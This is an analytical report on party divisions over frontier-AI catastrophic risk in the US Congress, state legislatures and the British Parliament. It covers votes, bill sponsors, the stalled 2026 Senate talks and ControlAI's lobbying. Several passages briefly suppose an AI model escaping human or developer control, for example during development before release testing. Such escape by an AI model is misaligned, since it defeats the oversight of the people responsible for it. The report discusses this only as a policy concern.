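The Republicans who called for action mostly talked about hacking and loss of control rather than extinction. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger to computer systems. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI and the country's future. Her request was urgent, but we can't tell from it whether she thinks AI could kill everyone.

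Republican leaders were much more dismissive. Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, disagreed with that description, though he wanted regulation to begin with the industry. (Tillis was about to retire, which made it easier for him to contradict Trump.)

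Other Republicans attacked the companies' motives. The left-leaning news site Raw Story collected several of their remarks in *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), under a headline about Republicans scoffing at apocalyptic warnings. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas accused large AI companies of "rent-seeking", meaning that they wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Senator Rick Scott of Florida said that companies had asked him for regulation for the same reason when he was governor. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for their own security products.

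These remarks are weaker evidence of disbelief than the headline suggests, because a danger can be real even if companies exaggerate it for profit. Budd also said that companies should focus their engineers on safety, though without slowing down. Less than two weeks earlier, according to Reuters, Cruz had pointed on the television programme *The View* to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". A researcher who scored only one of Cruz's two remarks could put him at either end of the scale, depending on which remark they used.

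Some on the left, like some Republicans, are suspicious of the AI companies. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that the companies' finances could be the real reason for a slowdown, and asked why Democrats were panicking when they could use existing laws. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker's wish for anonymity suggests that other Democrats may have doubts they don't state publicly.

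The timing may also have widened the party difference. The warnings came about eight weeks before the midterm elections, when Republicans controlled both chambers and Democrats could blame them for doing nothing. Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, blamed them in this way, saying Republicans "should be ashamed". Demanding action helped the Democrats' campaign but required Republicans to criticize their own leaders. Some of the difference in what members said therefore probably reflects which party was in power rather than how dangerous they thought AI was.

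### How the January findings have held up

The number of members who publicly take the danger seriously has grown considerably. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram 2026), published in November 2026, announced a tracker of statements on existential risk that builds on the January project. The tracker gives 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress one of its top two grades, which are for statements that take catastrophic risk seriously. These 162 members make up 30% of Congress, whereas the January list had roughly 20 members.

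The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the January list was about human-level AI and the new tracker covers a Congress with newly elected members. Claude also assigned the first round of grades. Amram checked those of almost every senator, but the House grades had less human review. Members with a top grade can also have quite different levels of commitment. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, got an A and has said that "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today", while Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, got a B. Even so, the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, and the increase fits Rozen's account of the September reaction.

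Joint letters and groups give a rough idea of the party balance, because members have to put their names to a shared text. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House urged their leaders to pass AI legislation before "true catastrophes occur" (press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Two months later, 19 Democrats and seven Republicans founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). The caucus's launch statement listed "loss of control over advanced systems" as one of the dangers.

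Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one in both efforts, even though Republicans held the House majority. Among the members on the January list who worried about safety, ten were Democrats and four were Republicans, a similar ratio. Signatures are an imperfect measure because Democrats led the letter and provided two of the caucus's three chairs, and may have found it easier to recruit colleagues they knew. The September letter's wording probably helped recruitment too, since it named infrastructure and the financial system as things to protect and did not ask members to endorse a prediction of extinction.

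The January finding that the most worried members are mostly Democrats still holds, but the finding that hardly anyone in Congress takes the danger seriously is out of date. The biggest change is among Republicans. In January, most of them had said nothing about the risk of extinction. Now the president and the Speaker have publicly dismissed the idea, so a Republican who warns about it has to contradict them. Seven Republicans joined the caucus in November, two months after Trump called the issue a hoax.

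## How do US legislators vote when a bill concerns frontier AI?

Signing a letter or joining a caucus is less politically risky for a legislator than voting for a law that party leaders oppose. In state legislatures, votes on frontier AI bills have ranged from nearly unanimous support in the New York Senate to a roughly party-line split in the California Senate. Congress has not yet held a recorded floor vote on such a bill. Its best-known AI vote, 99–1 in the Senate in July 2025, was about whether states may regulate AI at all. Bipartisan talks on a federal safety law stalled in September 2026, five weeks before Democrats won both chambers.

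### Votes in California and New York

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

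New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required safety protocols and incident reports, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder version and signed it that December. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

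The table compares vote totals in California and New York with the number of seats each party held at the time. The totals show the minimum number of votes that must have come from each party, but not the exact split. For example, if 58 senators voted yes and Democrats held only 41 seats, at least 17 Republicans must have voted yes.

| Bill and chamber | Yes–no | Seats (Dem.–Rep.) | What the total implies |
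|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Assembly | 48–16 | 62–17 | At least 14 Democrats did not vote yes |
| SB 1047, California Senate | 30–9 | 31–9 | Fits a pure party-line vote |
| SB 53, California Senate | 29–8 | 30–10 | At least two Republicans did not vote no |
| RAISE Act, New York Assembly | 119–22 | 103–47 | At least 16 Republicans voted yes |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate | 58–1 | 41–22 | At least 17 Republicans voted yes |

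The New York Senate comes closest to agreement between the parties. Among senators who voted, Republican support was at most about 6 percentage points below Democratic support. The party split in the Assembly is less certain. At most 22 of the 47 Republicans voted no, but if only 16 voted yes, most Republicans who voted opposed the bill.

California's Assembly vote on SB 1047 shows a split among Democrats. A California bill needs a majority of all the seats in a chamber, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no, but gives a member's opponents less to quote. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, openly opposed the bill and urged Governor Newsom to veto it.

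The California Senate also voted on SB 1047 twice. In May 2024 it passed the bill 32–1, so at most one Republican voted no. By the second vote in August, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had softened it, but the technology industry had campaigned hard against it, and nine senators voted no. The first vote probably reflects how little attention senators had paid more than what they thought of the risk.

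New York's RAISE Act was stricter than California's SB 53 but got more Republican votes, so strictness doesn't explain the difference between the two states. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators voted on banned the release of some models and set fines of up to $30 million, whereas SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and caps fines at $1 million per violation. One possible reason for the difference is that Republicans are a small minority in the New York Senate and can't stop a bill the Democrats want, so they lose little by voting yes. Another is that California's legislators heard more from the companies, many of which are based there.

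A broader study of state voting suggests that party matters more on other AI bills. In *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024), the political scientist Srinivas Parinandi and three colleagues examined which states adopted AI laws and how individual legislators voted. Democrats and more liberal legislators were more likely to support bills with strong consumer protections, while economic conditions such as unemployment helped predict which states legislated. These bills came before the frontier-safety bills and dealt with more ordinary uses of AI. The study is good evidence that AI bills can divide legislators along the same party lines as older disputes over regulating business, but it doesn't show whether bills on catastrophic risk do the same.

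### The 99–1 vote against a moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the whole package 215–214, with no Democratic votes. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium so that states that regulated AI would lose access to some federal broadband money.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including ones on child safety. She then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

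This vote does not prove that the parties agree on AI safety, though people sometimes cite it as proof. When it took place, no state had enacted a law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 was still in the legislature and the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision. The laws that senators were protecting dealt with issues such as fake sexual images, children's safety and, in Blackburn's Tennessee, the imitation of musicians' voices. Senators who thought that talk of human extinction was absurd could still have voted with the majority to protect those laws, or simply because they objected to Washington telling states what to do.

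Fewer senators opposed preemption than voted to remove the moratorium. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Fourteen months later he was negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws.

The party gap varied greatly with what members were voting on. In the House, about 99% of the Republicans who voted and no Democrats supported the package containing the moratorium, a gap of 99 points. In the Senate, 98% of Republicans and every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, a gap of 2 points. The House was also voting on taxes and health spending, so neither gap measures how far the parties disagreed about AI.

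### The Senate talks of September 2026

The most serious attempt at a federal safety law began as talks among three senators: Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz had scheduled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, but cancelled it to concentrate on child safety. The talks suddenly became urgent after the warnings from Anthropic researchers in early September. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people close to the talks thought this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators hoped to introduce it as early as the following week, and AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft.

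The public first learned the terms from Reuters. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised them on 14 September. The draft had three main parts:

- a duty of care, under which developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks
- a power for the government to block the release of some models it judged unsafe, which a company could challenge in federal court
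- an override of state AI laws

A duty of care, as in negligence law, requires a company to take reasonable precautions without listing them, and someone else judges whether the company did enough. This flexibility helps with a technology that changes every few months, but the duty's strength depends on who judges and what evidence they can get. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof of reasonable steps. If all the proof comes from the company's own tests, the secretary will have trouble disputing it.

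This helps to explain why the senators argued about who should run the safety tests. As Stan noted, Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators also had not settled how much power to give the government to block a release.

Cruz and Klobuchar may also have been worried about somewhat different dangers. Cruz described the bill as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar spoke more broadly of the risks posed by AI systems. A bill limited to weapons might do little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

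Democrats disagreed among themselves about how far to go. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, raised concerns publicly on 9 September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, wrote that the disagreements pointed to "a rocky road ahead". Khanna published a much tougher plan, with certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Two years earlier, he had asked Newsom to veto a less strict state bill.

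Outside groups also opposed the draft's override of state laws. In a joint letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked for binding standards set by government and compulsory independent audits. They also wanted states to remain free to add rules stricter than federal law, which the override would have prevented. The signatories included the conservative Institute for Family Studies as well as Common Cause and Public Citizen, two groups usually on the left. Support for keeping state laws therefore doesn't divide neatly by party among lobby groups, just as it didn't in the 99–1 vote.

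Another Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" that would let companies, rather than the government, shut down an AI system. He wanted to use unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* by Everett and Gold (2026), Kennedy said that a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

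*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the main talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of a bipartisan agreement so far, and that any committee meeting would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

Two days later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of Warner's other bills passed the Senate, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. Because a single objection shows only one senator's view, the blocked bill should not be counted as a party-line defeat.

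By late November there was still no agreed bill. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, blames a struggle over which committees should lead, rather than policy. Committee rivalry may well have slowed progress, but the disputes over testing and the override of state laws were about policy.

### Who sponsors which bills?

There are no floor votes, so sponsorship is the next best guide to what members of Congress are willing to support. The table lists the main federal proposals by leading sponsor.

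| Proposal | Leading sponsors | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy bill | Republican | Kill switch controlled by companies |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Democrat and Republican | Kill switch that a human can activate |
| Frontier Act (Trahan–Obernolte) | Democrat and Republican | Comprehensive regulation, with a new federal office |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft | Democrat and two Republicans | Duty of care, power to block models, override of state laws |
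| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Republican and Democrat | Federal programme to evaluate advanced models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Independent (Sanders) and Democrat (Casar) | Ban on superintelligence, pause in development |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is strict, and its lead sponsor, Josh Hawley, is a conservative Republican. It would require developers of advanced models to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, and a company that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. In September 2026 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, his Democratic co-sponsor, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it.

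In the House, the Frontier Act comes from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. A revised outline of the bill would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, according to Faisal. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want companies to build a kill switch into their systems. In January, Moran was among the few in his party to worry publicly about AI safety. Both proposals existed before the September warnings, but Solender reports that the warnings renewed interest in them.

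Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go much further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. According to the magazine *Reason*, their bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation programme depends on officials being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and lets companies continue if they pass. A ban makes more sense if you think that nobody can yet run a reliable test, or that building the system is dangerous in itself.

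The main bipartisan bills rely on testing, shutdown controls and duties on developers. The ban comes from two politicians on the left, and the kill switch that government would not control comes from a Republican acting alone. This is roughly what one would expect from the surveys of state and local officials. But legislators choose whether to sponsor a bill, and it takes only one willing Republican to make a bill look bipartisan. We can't infer much from Hawley's sponsorship about whether 5 or 25 other Republican senators would vote for a bill.

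The House did not vote on the Frontier Act before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess that ran past polling day, so nobody knows how many members would have voted for the bill.

### Democratic control from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, giving them full control for the first time since 2023, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The day after the election, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) put them at 54 or more Senate seats and, by an early Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a 19 November letter from Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026).

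These majorities let Democrats decide which bills come to the floor, but they are too small to turn those bills into law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats with 54 to 56 seats would need four to six Republicans even if they all voted together. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. On the early figures, Democrats would need 11 to 13 Republicans in the Senate and about 35 in the House. The House AI safety caucus founded in November had seven Republicans.

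In Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, said Democrats could get around a veto by adding AI rules to routine bills that Congress must pass every year. He also thought a crisis might create enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and said the probability of a law was "much higher" than people expected.

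The incoming Democratic leaders have been less specific about catastrophic risk than some of their members. Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader on 1 December, and Hakeem Jeffries is the incoming Speaker, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Two days after the election, Schumer listed protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres among his priorities. That cause is popular and clearly linked to AI, but it is unrelated to the risk of a model escaping human control.

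Chris Van Hollen, whom Schumer defeated, has warned more strongly than Schumer about AI's danger to humanity. The two men agree on most issues, and their contest was mostly about whether the party needed a new leader after Schumer's decade in the role. Van Hollen's defeat is therefore weak evidence of a setback for AI safety.

Other Democrats have more detailed plans. Trahan intends to push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a law clarifying when companies are liable for harm. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath, and has said that banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power over AI companies. Lofgren, who is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, is vaguer, talking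 about "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".

John Hickenlooper of Colorado tried to make AI an issue in the leadership race. His letter to Schumer and Van Hollen asked the next majority leader to have a plan ready on the first day that included outside evaluation of models and measures against cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also proposed a select committee on AI and asked the Senate to "consider banning" recursive self-improvement. Hickenlooper does not oppose the industry, and *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* by Gioino (2026) reports that he supports racing China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated.

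The day after the letter, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set up guardrails quickly. Mills' *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (2026) reported that calls for new restrictions grew louder on 25 November, after Axios reported safety alarms inside the leading AI companies. Democrats now broadly agree that Congress should act, but they are much further from agreeing on whether that means liability rules, compulsory testing or a ban.

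Newsom's shift suggests how quickly positions can change within a party. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he signed an order to bring forward a state law that would have outsiders oversee AI companies and require developers to be able to switch their systems off. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which contained versions of both ideas.

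### Do the parties agree on the danger and divide on the remedy?

The Senate talks are the best evidence for this claim. Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar all accepted that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe serious enough to need a law. They also agreed on much of the remedy, including a duty of care and a power to block models, both of which go well beyond voluntary promises. The questions they couldn't settle in time included who would test the models and how strong the government's powers would be.

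It's less clear that the legislators agreed on which catastrophe to prevent, and this affects the choice of remedy. If the main danger is that a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, it may be enough to test the finished model and block its release if it could give that kind of help. If the main danger is that the model itself escapes, a test just before release could come too late, because the model could escape while the company is still developing it. Supporters of testing and supporters of a pause therefore disagree partly about what the danger is.

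The claim also overstates how united each party is. Among Republicans, Hawley wants compulsory federal evaluation, while Kennedy wants companies to control their own off switch. Among Democrats, Newsom vetoed a bill that the Democratic majorities in his state's legislature had passed. Sanders wants to stop AI development, while Hickenlooper wants to win the AI race.

Many Republicans, including Trump and Johnson, don't publicly accept that frontier AI is dangerous. The small group of senators and House members who negotiate these bills can fairly be described as agreeing on the danger but disagreeing about the remedy, but this hasn't been shown to hold for the parties as a whole.

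At least 33 Republican legislators in New York voted for a binding rule on frontier AI, so Republicans elsewhere won't necessarily reject one. But the New York legislators voted before their party's president called the danger a hoax, and congressional Republicans will vote after. Democrats will also choose which AI bills reach the floor from January, and may pick some to force Republicans into difficult votes. A wide party gap on those bills could reflect that choice as well as any disagreement about the risk.

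## Do parties in Britain and other parliamentary systems divide over AI risk?

In Britain, Conservative and Labour governments have both treated catastrophic risk from frontier AI as a serious possibility, but neither has passed a law requiring developers to guard against it. Labour promised such a law in opposition and has put it off in office, so holding power seems to have affected its position more than ideology has. Most of the pressure for a law comes from backbenchers (members without a government or party post) in several parties. The European Parliament passed binding rules with votes from both left and right, although those rules cover much more than catastrophic risk.

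### British governments since 2023

Under Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from 2022 to 2024, Britain warned about frontier AI but chose non-binding measures to govern it. A House of Lords Library briefing explains that his government's 2023 white paper set principles for how people use AI and did not regulate the technology itself. That November, Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, where attending countries signed a declaration on AI safety that covered loss of control over AI. His government also founded the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, but companies could refuse to take part.

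Some Conservatives wanted more regulation. In November 2023 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to regulate AI (Brown, 2023, *Private Members' Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*). He told the Lords the following March that it was "time to legislate and to lead" (Hansard, 2024, *Second Reading*), but his party's ministers disagreed.

The parties' positions were furthest apart at the July 2024 election. Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar* contrasted the Conservatives' "light touch" with the careful regulation, especially of frontier AI, that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens wanted. Reform UK, to the Conservatives' right, did not mention AI in its manifesto. The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you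 should vote for*, an academic blog post, recommended the Conservatives to voters who wanted fewer restrictions on innovation, but noted that the party also claimed to lead the world on AI safety. The parties disagreed over whether governance should be hard or soft, and supporting the Conservative position did not require denying the danger.

Labour won and repeated its promise in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws. In March 2025 a minister said a public consultation would follow "in due course". By June, according to the Guardian, ministers had dropped a short AI bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told a committee of MPs that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of one big bill. Britain still had no law specific to AI at that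 point. The House of Lords Library gives all these dates.

Labour kept the Conservatives' testing institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes how Britain built up AI expertise over three years "across multiple Conservative and Labour governments". By then Labour had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet meetings.

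Burnham has spoken about the danger more strongly than any American party leader. On 30 November 2026 he told senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself in ways people could not understand or be sure of controlling, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. He asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter in which its leaders said, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. He also proposed four international "guardrails":

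- human control over AI systems
- openness about risks and incidents
- independent checks on developers
- protection against misuse

But he wanted other countries to agree to these first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek common standards before introducing a dedicated law at home. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also rejected compulsory independent testing, arguing that Britain could lose access to models built abroad if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

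Narayan had given a stranger reason at the Labour Party conference in late September, that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan had overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks a civil claim from the owners, but can avoid that by buying licences. Copyright law also doesn't stop someone from building a dangerous model in California and selling it in Britain.

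The government is open to some binding rules. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026 that would give it very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. This would be a form of hard governance, but ministers could choose when to use the power, whereas the compulsory testing that Reynolds rejected would apply to every frontier developer.

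### Is it party, or being in government?

Labour's record fits the idea that parties become more cautious about regulating once they take office. If a company responds to a new law by withholding its best model from Britain, voters will blame the government rather than the opposition. Ministers also hear a lot from the industry. An analysis of official disclosures by lgonza and a co-author counted at least 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at the technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, in which industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one.

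But other circumstances also changed after Labour took office. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and opposed strict AI rules, which made it riskier for Britain to regulate American companies. Labour might have acted if it had won a year or two earlier. A single change of government isn't enough to separate the effect of taking office from the effect of other events.

The Conservatives' behaviour since 2024 fits the explanation less well, because they are in opposition but are not demanding binding rules. In a Commons debate in December 2025, their spokesman, Ben Spencer, criticised Labour for repeatedly delaying its promised regulation, on the grounds that uncertainty put off investors. He warned against copying the European Union's approach and did not offer a bill of his own. The Liberal Democrats, also in opposition, asked in the same debate when the AI bill would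 arrive. So ideology probably affects what a party asks for in opposition, even though Labour and the Conservatives have both been slow to legislate in office.

Viscount Camrose was the minister for AI in Sunak's government, which decided against an AI law. Since leaving office, he has signed a statement calling for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, but as a minister he could not have signed the statement without contradicting his government.

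### ControlAI's campaign

The statement Camrose signed comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI policy adviser García Martínez, describes how the campaign began. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

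García Martínez first looked for members already interested in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction. She followed up repeatedly and asked everyone she met to suggest a colleague. Each briefing took about 45 minutes. She found it best to start with the 2023 statement in which leading scientists and company heads said "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, and to let the politician read the signatories' names. She then explained why AI might escape human control. At the end she asked the politician to support ControlAI's campaign in public, and about one in three did.

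Most of the people she met had never considered the risk. She estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. One good meeting can change opinions this unformed, and they could change again if a party leader told members what to think.

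The campaign grew quickly, reaching 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza and the co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The campaign had held more than 160 meetings by then, and about 48.5% of the politicians who did not support it before a meeting went on to sign. Roughly three full-time staff did the parliamentary work.

Signatories don't necessarily expect AI to kill everyone. The short text on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page mentions extinction only by noting that experts have called the risk a priority. It states directly that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" and asks Britain to deliver on its promise of binding rules. A Conservative might sign partly to remind voters of a promise that Labour has not kept.

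### Who signed, by party

In May 2026, ControlAI's page listed 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures without giving their parties. The table adds the party each MP and peer sat for. Shares of Commons seats are from the 2024 election.

| Party | MPs who signed | Share of signing MPs | Share of Commons seats | Peers who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 57% | 63% | 9 |
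| Conservative | 3 | 7% | 19% | 17 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 2% | 11% | 3 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 11% | 1% | 0 |
| Green | 4 | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Plaid Cymru (Wales) | 4 | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 5% | under 1% | 0 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 0% | 1% | 0 |
| Crossbench, bishops and non-affiliated | n/a | n/a | n/a | 14 |

In the Commons, 6% of Labour MPs and 2.5% of Conservatives signed, a gap of less than 4 points that four more Conservative signatures would almost have closed. The difference between large and small parties is bigger. Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 signed, as did five of the nine Scottish Nationalists. Being on the left doesn't fully explain this, because most of Labour is on the left too. The Liberal Democrats signed at a lower rate than the Conservatives, even though their front bench wants an AI bill. Small parties may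 be easier to recruit because once one of four colleagues has signed, the other three will hear about it.

The pattern reverses in the House of Lords, where Conservatives hold about a third of the seats and provided 39% of the signing peers, while Labour holds about a quarter and provided 20%. If conservative ideology made people dismiss catastrophic risk, it should do so in both chambers. However, peers don't have to win elections, and many have finished their ministerial careers, so they lose little by annoying their leaders.

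Being in government also holds down Labour's figure. Well over 100 Labour MPs are ministers or unpaid aides to ministers, and they can't publicly press the government for a law it doesn't want to introduce. Among those free to sign, the rate is nearer 9%. Several who did sign, including John McDonnell, Rachael Maskell, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman, had been temporarily suspended from the parliamentary party after rebelling on other issues. A list like this therefore measures independence from party leaders as well as concern about AI.

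### Meetings and selection

The number of signatures from a party depends on how many of its members ControlAI met and how many of those it persuaded:

share who signed = share who had a meeting × share of those who then signed

If ControlAI's 48.5% success rate applied equally to both main parties, it would have needed to meet about 12.5% of Labour MPs and 5% of Conservative MPs to get the result in the table (ignoring the few who signed without a meeting). The whole gap between the parties would then come from who agreed to a meeting. The gap could also come from Conservatives being harder to persuade. ControlAI has not published its meetings by party, so the signatures are consistent with either explanation.

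The people who agreed to meet were probably more open to the argument than those who ignored the emails, so a success rate of one in three or one in two can't be applied to Parliament as a whole. ControlAI also reports its own results. The list of names is public and easy to check, but the number of meetings isn't.

The assessment by lgonza and the co-author doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on ControlAI's figures and both of them belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. They disclosed this conflict of interest and invited criticism. They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that it was among the fastest they had found. Several of the comparisons are loose, because one campaign recruited local councillors, another collected pledges from voters, and others counted members that parliamentary groups had gained over decades.

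Three of the eight campaigns asked MPs to support a specific measure: Zero Hour wanted a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on leaving the EU, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted a law on climate change. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, so counting only MPs gives a fairer comparison.

| Campaign | MPs recruited | Time taken | MPs a year |
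|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

By this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, but its task was harder. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. The Big Ask had around 200,000 people write to their MPs, and it asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and was asking politicians about a danger most had never thought about. Its results are impressive for three people, but 46 MPs is only 7% of the Commons.

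### Debates, an amendment and a bill

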